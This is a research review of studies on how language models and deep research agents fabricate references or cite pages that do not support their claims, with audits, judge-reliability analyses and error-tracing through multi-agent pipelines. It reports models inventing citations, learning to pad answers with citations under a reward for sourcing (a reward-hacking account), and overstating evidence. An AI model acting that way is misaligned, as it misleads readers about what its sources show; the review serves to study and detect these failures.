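Post-training also raised fabrication across all four prompts combined. On questions about obscure works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. With all fifteen checkpoints included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Most of the increase came early in post-training. Over all questions, the smaller Llama model fabricated in 9% of its answers as a base model, 36% after supervised fine-tuning, 51% after preference optimization and 53% at the end.

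The registered prediction failed, however. Fabrication also rose for known works, and not detectably more slowly than for obscure ones. On twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication grew 9% faster per stage for obscure works than for known ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% slower to 21% faster. That result is weak evidence by itself, because Naboulsi had planned to use 23 checkpoints and the smaller set had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimate moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, with the odds growing 7% slower for obscure works. A small effect is still possible, but the data don't support the idea that fabrication increases faster for obscure works.

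### Rewards for the appearance of sourcing

To find out whether a careless evaluator would favour the models that fabricate more, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the venues look. It had no information about whether the cited works exist. After training on Llama-based answers, it was tested on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final, post-trained version. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs.

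Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal counts, the preference fell to 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. The result shows what a count-based reward would favour, but not that the rewards used to train real models work this way.

Evidence on whether people prefer answers with more citations is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of search-equipped chatbots did, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, instead found a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those votes, from people who could open the sources. An answer with one standard deviation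 more citations than its rival was 3.5 points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

Not all automatic judges favor answers with more citations either. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs of answers without access to the sources. Skywork-Critic, the one trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. These are correlations, but they suggest that preference training may not always reward extra references.

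If a validator requires ten references, or one in every paragraph, an invented reference meets the requirement as well as a real one. A validator that returns a draft with a request for more sources may also cause fabrication, since a similar request more than doubled the fabrication rate in Naboulsi's post-trained checkpoints. The effect may be smaller for an agent that can search, which Naboulsi didn't test. A safer design accepts "no source found" as an answer and, like ScientistCrew, limits citations to retrieved works.

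Asking for more references can also lower their accuracy. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 5, 10 or 15 references per prompt from memory. All nine got a smaller share of titles right when asked for 15 references than when asked for 5. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 39% to 29%.

### Reward hacking or instruction-following

On the reward-hacking account, post-training taught models to produce references because raters or reward models scored answers higher when they looked sourced. A more ordinary explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model that is told to give two citations and can't look anything up will write two, whether or not it can recall real ones. Under both accounts, asking for sources should increase fabrication after post-training. The length control doesn't distinguish between them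 because it rules out only verbosity.

Some of the evidence fits instruction-following better. Much of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and has no reward to exploit, though whoever chose the examples may have preferred ones with references. When Chen and colleagues fixed the number of references at five per prompt, Qwen3-30B got every field right in 5.0% of references as a base model and 6.8% after instruction tuning. In this pair of models, post-training didn't make individual references less accurate. It may raise the share of answers with a fabrication largely by making models cite more.

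Naboulsi's results are consistent with this. Adjusting for the number of citations shrank the main effect on fifteen checkpoints from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. But this isn't conclusive, since a reward for quantity would also work by making models cite more. The adjustment is also hard to interpret because the prompt changes the number of citations.

Deciding between the two accounts would require training copies of the same model with different rewards and comparing how often they fabricate. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did part of this in *Better Call Reward*, training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. Citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. The share of answers that reached a "yes" or "no" fell from 90% to 11%, at least partly because the text hit the length limit first.

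The experiment shows that a model will learn to cite more when it is rewarded for citing, but it doesn't give a fabrication rate. All 12 case names extracted from a sample of the trained model's answers passed an automatic plausibility check, but for case names the check required only that each party's name have at least three characters. Sahoo and Shenk note that some of the cases may be real. They used one model and one training run. They recommend rewarding only citations that match a record in a case-law database.

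### Looking for fabrication inside the model

Whatever causes a model to invent a reference, doing so might leave a trace inside the model. Naboulsi looked for one in the hidden states of Tülu 3 8B, the final post-trained version of the smaller Llama model. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes at each token on the way to its output. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from them.

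The first probe was trained to separate true from false general statements and did so with an AUROC of 0.947. On citations it scored 0.434, no better than guessing. A second probe, trained on real and fabricated citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it hadn't seen. A probe for question difficulty scored only 0.522, so the second probe was probably not just detecting hard questions.

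The signal seems to be specific to each kind of error. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B for errors in authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs. Each probe worked on its own field (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but scored near chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). A developer would therefore need labelled examples of each kind of error, as well as access to the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows only that fabricated and real references leave different patterns in those states, not that the model knows a reference is fake. Naboulsi's result also comes from a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, because there wasn't enough computing power for the planned test on the 70-billion-parameter one.

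### How accurate the rates are

The fabrication rates depend on the judge model, and Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test it. In a pilot of 50 citations, the full procedure matched 96% of the labels, but 88% of the citations were real, so calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder set of 150 citations, the procedure's weighted accuracy was 72%. It caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it judged fabricated really were.

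The judge's behavior also changed about halfway through its 31,980 judgments. The share of judgments made with no recorded search effort rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%. The search effort later recovered, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed at 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the models probably hadn't become worse.

A judge's drift distorts a comparison less if it affects both sides equally. Naboulsi found no detectable difference in the drift between prompts (p = 0.12) or training stages (p = 0.83). A further test, based on the judge's search effort, did detect a difference, but almost entirely for the prompt that allowed uncertainty. The large gap between post-trained and base models is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

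All the checkpoints were open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and Naboulsi never ran the planned comparison with closed models. The study also measures only whether cited works exist. Naboulsi had meant to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the judge's instructions ruled out assessing support and included no verdict for such citations.

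## Working links, unsupported facts: an audit of reports from 14 models

Naboulsi didn't count unsupported citations, but a team at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026). The team ran 14 language models as research agents and had them write cited reports. The 130 queries came from BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information online, and from the 100 expert-written research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

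### From a report to claim-citation pairs

The agents write in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, links and footnotes with ordinary punctuation. A parser turns each report into a tree of these elements, collects the citations and splits the prose into sentences. It recognises numbered references, footnotes and inline links, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three references. The process uses no language model, so the same report always yields the same pairs.

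The parser also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, because models often use one reference for several related claims.

Suppose a paragraph reads, "Marrowby fitted acoustic sensors in 2018. It halved its water leaks within two years. Household bills then fell by a tenth." The one citation is a link at the end, to a page that confirms only the fall in bills. The rule pairs the link with all three sentences, and one pair passes, so measured support is 33%. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule for its main results, in which a citation covers only the nearest claim before it. That rule would give one pair, 100% support and two uncited sentences.

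Either rule can be wrong. If the writer meant the link to cover the whole paragraph, the narrower rule misses two unsupported sentences. The backward rule catches them, but it records two failures for a good citation if the writer meant the link only for the last sentence.

Two other features of the method can lower the score. The judge receives each sentence without the rest of the report, so it may not be able to tell that "it" means Marrowby. The judge also compares the sentence with one source at a time. Liu and colleagues' sentence about cycling could therefore fail against both of the pages it cites.

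### Three tests

Each pair goes through three pass-or-fail tests, which become harder to pass:

- **The link works** if a program can fetch the page. Missing pages, timeouts and blocked access all count as failures. Some of the blocked pages would open normally in a browser, since many publishers and government agencies shut out automated readers, as *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) points out.
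- **The page is relevant** if a judge model decides that it covers the same topic as the claim. The judge sees at most 5,000 characters of the page, or roughly 800 words.
- **The facts have support** if a judge model finds that the page backs the claim's facts, numbers and dates, or is consistent with them. The pair fails if the page contradicts the facts or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

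A follow-up from the same group, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the page is about Taylor series, but the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum, so the sentence fails the last test.

The table shows eight of the 14 models. The first column of figures gives the share of queries for which each model produced a report with valid citations.

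| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
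| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, yet more than half of its claim-source pairs failed the fact check. A validator that tested only links and topics would have passed nearly all of those pairs. The three open models often produced no cited report.

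Each model may have answered only 30 queries, rather than 130. Every success rate in the results is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and 130 queries per model could not produce these rates (83.3% of 130 is 108.3, which is not a whole number). If so, the scores for Pixtral Large, which succeeded on 16.7% of its queries, come from five reports.

### How far to trust the percentages

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited sources support a model's statements, so GPT-5.4's 47.7% doesn't imply that half of its statements were false. The paper's error analysis covers only broken links, so readers can't tell how many of the failures were contradictions rather than omissions or doubtful cases.

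The fact check also depends on a judge model, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. Spread over the 14 models, that is about four to seven judgments each, too few to show whether the judge graded one company's writing style more harshly than another's.

Leung and colleagues provide a better test of such judges. They prepared one long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its cited claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models labelled the 624 resulting claim-citation pairs, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disagreements. Eight judge models then scored the same pairs. They caught about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, but they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that did support their claims.

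Errors of that size could change the audit's results considerably. If 80 of a report's 100 pairs have support, a judge that wrongly rejects 18% of them passes 65, while one that wrongly rejects 47% passes only 42. The error rates come from a single, deliberately corrupted report and may not carry over to ordinary ones. Still, they suggest that the audit's figures for the frontier models are more likely to be too low than too high. (Goo and colleagues also found that reported rates of unsupported citations depend on the verifier.)

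An earlier check on some of the same research tasks gave much higher scores. In 2025, Du and colleagues found support for between 78% and 90% of citations from four commercial deep research agents. They used a language model to pick out each statement with its source, whereas Onweller and colleagues apply a fixed backward rule. They also merged statements that repeated the same fact, and used different agents and a different judge. These differences seem more likely to explain much of the gap than newer models becoming so much worse at citing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system on a third benchmark, DRACO, scored 65% for citation quality.

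The safest conclusion from the contrast between the audit's columns is that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The exact share of unsupported claims is uncertain.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search. They capped the number of tool calls (searches and other actions) at seven levels and repeated the three tests. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but factual support fell:

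| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as a drop of about 42%, which is the mean of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its support and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. GPT-5.4 declined unevenly, losing 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 at the last step.

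Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: a model with more sources to combine mixes up which fact came from which source. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. An agent that has searched more may write sentences that draw on several pages, and these can fail when the judge sees one page at a time. It may also write longer passages between citations, which gives the backward rule more sentences to assign. Either change could lower measured support even if the agent used each source as accurately as before.

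The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and some may be very small. Opus 4.6's three scores at 10 calls (92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4%) are consistent with 39 pairs or a multiple of 39. With 39 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 74.4% score would be about ±14 points. The model's 80% score at 2 calls could be four pairs out of five.

The results also fit poorly with the main benchmark, where frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls. If those counts are per query, GPT-5.4 had 47.7% support after at least 73 calls in the benchmark, compared with 35.5% and 37.2% at caps of 70 and 100 here. Something other than the amount of searching must account for the gap of roughly ten points.

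More searching can still improve an agent's answers. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, found that models with high reasoning settings kept improving with larger tool-call budgets, although several other systems levelled off early. A developer who capped searches to protect the citations might therefore get worse answers. An audit of finished reports can't show where the errors arise. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) takes up that question for systems made of several agents.

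### Newer agents and the pages they don't open

Newer models have since replaced those in the audit. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined seven more recent systems for a related fault, which is drawing conclusions stronger than the cited evidence as a whole. This can happen even if each citation supports the conclusion.

For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collects supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looks for limits and counter-evidence. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement. On one set of questions, 29% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These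 shares may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more (correlation 0.37), but within a single system the correlation was only 0.03. Overstatement is a different measure from support for individual sentences, so this result doesn't refute the overload explanation, but it shows that a pattern across systems may not hold within any one of them.

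Singha Roy and colleagues also checked which cited pages the agents had opened. Luna had opened 19% and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna relied mostly on search-result snippets, typically about 585 characters long, so it missed any qualifications further down the page. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the agents to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying the documents without that instruction helped much less. Some unsupported claims may therefore come from reading too little rather than from overload.

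Evidence on even newer models is limited to narrower tasks. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, papers related to a research question. The systems made 38 claims that one of these papers was a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them (68%, with a wide margin of error of 38% to 100%).

### How much of a source the checker should read

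A checker can also wrongly mark a fact as absent if it reads too little of the page. Onweller and colleagues state a 5,000-character limit for the relevance test but give none for the fact check. If the same limit applied there, the checker would have missed any fact that appeared only later on the page.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the share of claims judged fully supported depended heavily on how much source text the researchers checked. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required an exact quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98% of its claims. Those quotations alone fully supported only 37% of the claims, though nearly all had at least partial support. When the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85%. The model had usually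 quoted too little from a section that did contain the evidence.

*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checker for scientific papers. It first retrieves the cited paper's abstract and asks GPT-5.4 whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. Either of the first two answers is final. If the abstract gives too little information, the checker fetches the full paper, divides it into chunks, and uses embeddings to find up to two chunks closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4 then judges the claim from those chunks and the abstract.

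Sadeghi and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 for the first step because it is cautious. In trials on 565 claims, it answered "not enough information" for 33% of those that the abstract supported. Here that error only leads to more reading, though it would be a serious weakness in a checker that stopped at the abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and marked 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle as supported. In this design, that answer would end the check before anyone opened the paper.

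The checker settled 61 of the 91 test claims from the abstract and got 57 of them right. Of the 30 that went to the second step, it correctly resolved 13, correctly left 9 undecided, wrongly left 1 undecided, and gave a wrong verdict on 7. Its overall micro-F1, which here is the percentage of correct verdicts, was 86.7, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4 using only abstracts, a difference of about four claims.

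Reading the full text may not have produced this gain. When GPT-4 handled both steps, access to full papers slightly lowered its score, from 82.2 to 81.3. The score improved when a cautious model passed its undecided cases to a different model, so part of the gain may come from having a second model judge the same abstract. No experiment tested this by having GPT-4 reread the abstract alone.

The benchmark is also poorly suited to the question because its gold labels are based only on abstracts. If the evidence for a claim appears only in the body of the paper, the correct label is "not enough information", and a checker that finds the evidence is marked wrong. Some of the seven wrong verdicts could have this cause. A fair test would need people to label each claim against the whole paper.

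Even so, the basic rule would suit an audit of web reports. When a fact is missing from the part of a page the judge has read, the checker should search the rest before recording a failure. It also needs a verdict for sources it can't read in full, like the "unverifiable" that ScientistCrew's citation auditor uses. Sadeghi and colleagues retrieved abstracts for 95% of 412 cited papers but full texts for only 81%.

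## Tracing an unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced it

An audit of a finished report can show that a citation fails, but the developer still has to find what to repair. Many deep research systems consist of several agents, and any of them may have introduced the error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues trace unsupported sentences back through such systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it received.

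### How a claim and its source come apart

The study covers NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher retrieves web pages and reduces them to excerpts or short summaries. A researcher combines these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts it chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it.

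The orchestrator therefore writes mostly from notes, without reading the pages behind them. If a researcher merges three pages into one paragraph and puts all the links at the end, the orchestrator has to guess which link belongs to which fact. A model can also change the text a little each time it rewrites it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that the best models tested had corrupted about 25% of a document's content after 20 editing interactions.

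One of AI-Q's reports shows how an invented claim can end up with citations to real sources. A search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to two of the pages. The orchestrator then restated it in softer words with three links, all to real articles.

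AI-Q's built-in citation check can't catch an unsupported sentence. According to *Deep Researcher Agent*, a page of NVIDIA's documentation for the system, the check compares each link in the report with a record of what the search tools returned and removes any link that has no match. A link to a retrieved page therefore passes even if the page doesn't support the sentence.

### The test at each hand-off

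Hirsch and colleagues assume that each agent's inputs were true to their sources and correctly cited, then test whether the agent wrote only what those inputs support and carried the citations forward. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, checks one sentence at a time.

Suppose the orchestrator has two notes from a researcher. One reads, "Marrowby halved its water leaks within two years of fitting sensors [1]." The other reads, "Marrowby's sensors cost £2 million [2]." The orchestrator writes, "Marrowby halved its water leaks within two years of fitting sensors that cost £2 million [1]."

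1. The judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, even in part, and checks whether the passages together support all of it. The two notes do. If neither had mentioned the cost, the verdict would be "hallucination" and the test would stop.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage, sets aside any passage that has none, and checks again whether the rest support the sentence. Both notes have citations, so the sentence passes. If the note about the cost had none, the verdict would be "uncited input reliance".
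3. The judge looks at the sentence's own citations. If there were none, the verdict would be "uncited output". Otherwise it keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence and checks support a last time. The sentence cites only [1], so the note about the cost drops out, and nothing remains to support the £2 million. The verdict is "insufficient citations".

Adding [2] to the sentence would make it correct. Each of the four errors calls for a different repair:

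| Error | What went wrong | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | Delete the claim or research it again |
| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support it, but part of that support has no citation | Find a source for the input |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none | Restore the citations |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence kept only some of the citations it needs | Add the missing ones |

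The last check can be too strict. If a note gives two links for the same fact and the orchestrator keeps one, the method sets the note aside and reports insufficient citations, even if the remaining link supports the fact by itself.

"Hallucination" also has a narrower meaning here, because the judge compares a sentence only with the agent's inputs. One AI-Q report included a sentence about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety. The sentence failed the hand-off test, although some of the details missing from the notes appeared on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that these details came from the model's existing knowledge.

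A simpler test checks whether the full page supports excerpts copied directly from it. An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context.

### Error rates and the origin of final errors

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 tasks and checked up to ten sentences per agent on each task, leaving out sentences that needed no citation. This gives an error rate for each agent, but many of the errors never reach a reader because the final report uses only part of what the agents write.

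They therefore also worked backwards from the final reports, starting with sentences whose citations didn't support them. They applied the hand-off test to the agent that wrote each sentence. If the agent failed, the trace ended there. If it passed, they repeated the test on the agent that had written the supporting passages, and continued until they found a fault or reached a web page. For the Space Force claim, the orchestrator and the researcher both pass, and the trace ends at the search tool's summary.

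| System | Agent | Its sentences or excerpts with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts | 6.4% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
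| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search summaries, which each cover up to three pages, did much worse than the single-page summaries in the other systems. The number of pages may not be the whole reason, since a commercial search service produces AI-Q's summaries, while the other systems produce theirs with language models they run themselves.

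The choice of model probably matters too. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by the researcher, which ran on the small open model Nemotron Nano 30B, compared with 31% of those by the orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b for every agent, and hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability explains this pattern better than the agent's place in the chain, but they didn't swap the models to test this.

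Of the 236 errors traced in AI-Q's final reports, 200 came from the orchestrator, 35 from researchers and one from a search summary. About 31% were hallucinations (30% of the orchestrator's errors and 37% of the researchers'). The rest were citation errors, in which the system had the information but lost its source or never recorded one.

The trace attributes 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, but a perfect orchestrator wouldn't necessarily remove that many. The trace works backwards and stops at the first fault it meets, so it attributes each error to the last agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace records an uncited output and misses the invention. Restoring the citation would only attach a link to an invented fact. This could be common, since AI-Q's researcher erred in most of its sentences.

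Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, instead traced chains of dependent errors back to the earliest one. They tested six research agents and divided each run into thirds. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones fell in the first third. The two studies' results don't conflict, because they used different systems and Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that tend to provoke hallucinations. But if AI-Q's errors were traced to the earliest fault, some of the 200 attributed to the orchestrator would presumably be attributed to the researcher agents instead.

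An agent can score well even when the final report is poorly cited. MS-Agent's orchestrator passed the hand-off test on 83.2% of sentences, yet citation recall for the final reports was only 28.5%. Many of the faults came from the reporter's draft, which the orchestrator edits. Some final reports also cited the system's internal notes by ID, as in "[Note: 02e74b]". These citations are useless to a reader, so Hirsch and colleagues ignored them. A simple script could easily catch them. For comparison, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

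NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a later version of AI-Q in which a separate writer agent composes the final report, so the orchestrator's share may not apply to that version.

### How reliable the verdicts are

To test the judge, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. Two students labeled each sentence with one of the four errors, "no issues" or "needs no citation", and a third settled any disagreement. The judge's label matched the students' for 38 of the 50 sentences (76%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. It was 0.71 between the two students, so some of the sentences were hard for people to classify too.

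With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%. An error rate of that size can't explain the gap between 3.8% and 70.8% in AI-Q, but it could easily account for the difference between hallucination rates of 30% and 37%. The paper doesn't break the disagreements down by label, so readers can't tell whether the judge reports too many hallucinations or too few.

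The sentences all came from final reports, so the students tested the method only on the orchestrator's writing. They didn't check its verdicts on researchers or on the other two systems. A trace that passes through two agents needs two correct verdicts. If each is right 76% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are right only 58% of the time. Most of AI-Q's traces ended at the orchestrator, so this lower accuracy mainly affects the errors traced further back.

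Other methods also have difficulty finding the faulty step. *AgentHallu* (2026) used 693 agent runs to test whether models could identify the step that caused a hallucination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 41.1% of the time, but only 11.6% of the time when the hallucination involved tool use. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduced a set of 1,000 research runs with the harmful errors marked. Its auditing method follows each claim through the run and checks it against the evidence there, much as Hirsch and colleagues do. This improved error location by up to 30 percentage points.

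A trace also needs a log of what each agent received, because the agents' own reports can be wrong about where an error began. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, planted faults in a simulated supply chain of six agents and had another model name the step where each fault began. In one set of runs, the agents' reports did not identify the true origin in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditing model found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents.

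Arslan then deleted only the line in which each agent named a suspect. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in the same cases, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had named the true origin. Agents' suspicions therefore help the auditor only if they are usually right.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used their results to choose two changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 tasks. One change replaced the researcher agents' notes with excerpts from the pages they cited, because excerpts had the lowest error rate in the system. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

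| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points without lowering the quality score. The standard errors, shown after the ± signs, are 3 to 4 points for recall, nearly as large as the gain, so chance could explain it. All versions ran on the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report one.

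A further trace suggests that the added instruction only partly worked. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, because uncited input reliance and insufficient citations together rose from 22% to 47%. The orchestrator may have started adding a citation to sentences that previously had none, without always including every source they needed. Counting only uncited sentences would have made the repair look much more successful than it was.

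### Checking each hand-off or only the final report

A hand-off check shows whether an uncited sentence lost its citation or was invented, which a reader can't tell from the final report alone. Checking between agents, as ScientistCrew does with code, also lets a system correct a note before other agents build on it. The judge has less to read too, because it compares a sentence with one agent's inputs instead of the full text of what may be hundreds of pages.

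Earlier drafts can also make a fabricated claim easier to spot. In another AI-Q run, a researcher agent made up a scheduling feature for Google's Kubernetes service, including the commands to run it, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague phrase about "scheduled bounds on node pools". A judge might accept that phrase, but the made-up commands in the earlier draft are plainly missing from the documentation.

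A hand-off check treats the inputs as sound, so it can miss errors already in them. If a developer tests only the orchestrator, the Space Force claim passes, because the orchestrator reported its notes faithfully. Checking every step back to the web pages largely solves this problem, but small distortions can still add up. The judge's instructions allow it to rate a sentence "fully supported" when the inputs support most of the information in it. Suppose a page says that leaks fell by "almost half in some districts". A summary might shorten this to "almost half", and a note might then say "halved". Each change could pass, although the page doesn't support the final wording.

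Checking the final report directly against the cited pages avoids this problem. It also skips errors that never reach the reader and doesn't require the system's logs. It can accept a sentence that the agent's notes don't support, like the one about the Japanese study, if the cited page supports it. A developer who has the logs can use this check to find the sentences that fail and then trace only those, as Hirsch and colleagues did.

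Neither check tests whether the original pages are reliable or independent of one another. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 made-up cases in which several web pages repeat a claim that goes back to a single weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Every page supports the claim, so a sentence that cites all of them passes. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak origin in 97 cases. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, 76 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary as a separate label cut that number to 3.

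Jiao and colleagues ran the hand-off experiment only on GPT-4o and three other older OpenAI models. The label also has to be correct. In a test with a deliberately poor labeller, the answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was correct.

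## Five verifiers, one set of citations, and a bound on missed errors

An audit that uses a single verifier can't show how much its result depends on that verifier. Goo and colleagues had five verifiers judge the same cited answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They then used human labels to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of unsupported citations, even when the verifier is imperfect.

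### The same answers, five rates

Four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters answered questions that draw on several scientific papers. Each model was tested in two published research pipelines (OpenScholar and PaperQA2) and in a bare setting with no retrieval step. Goo and colleagues kept the retrieved passages fixed, so the results reflect how the models cite rather than how well they search.

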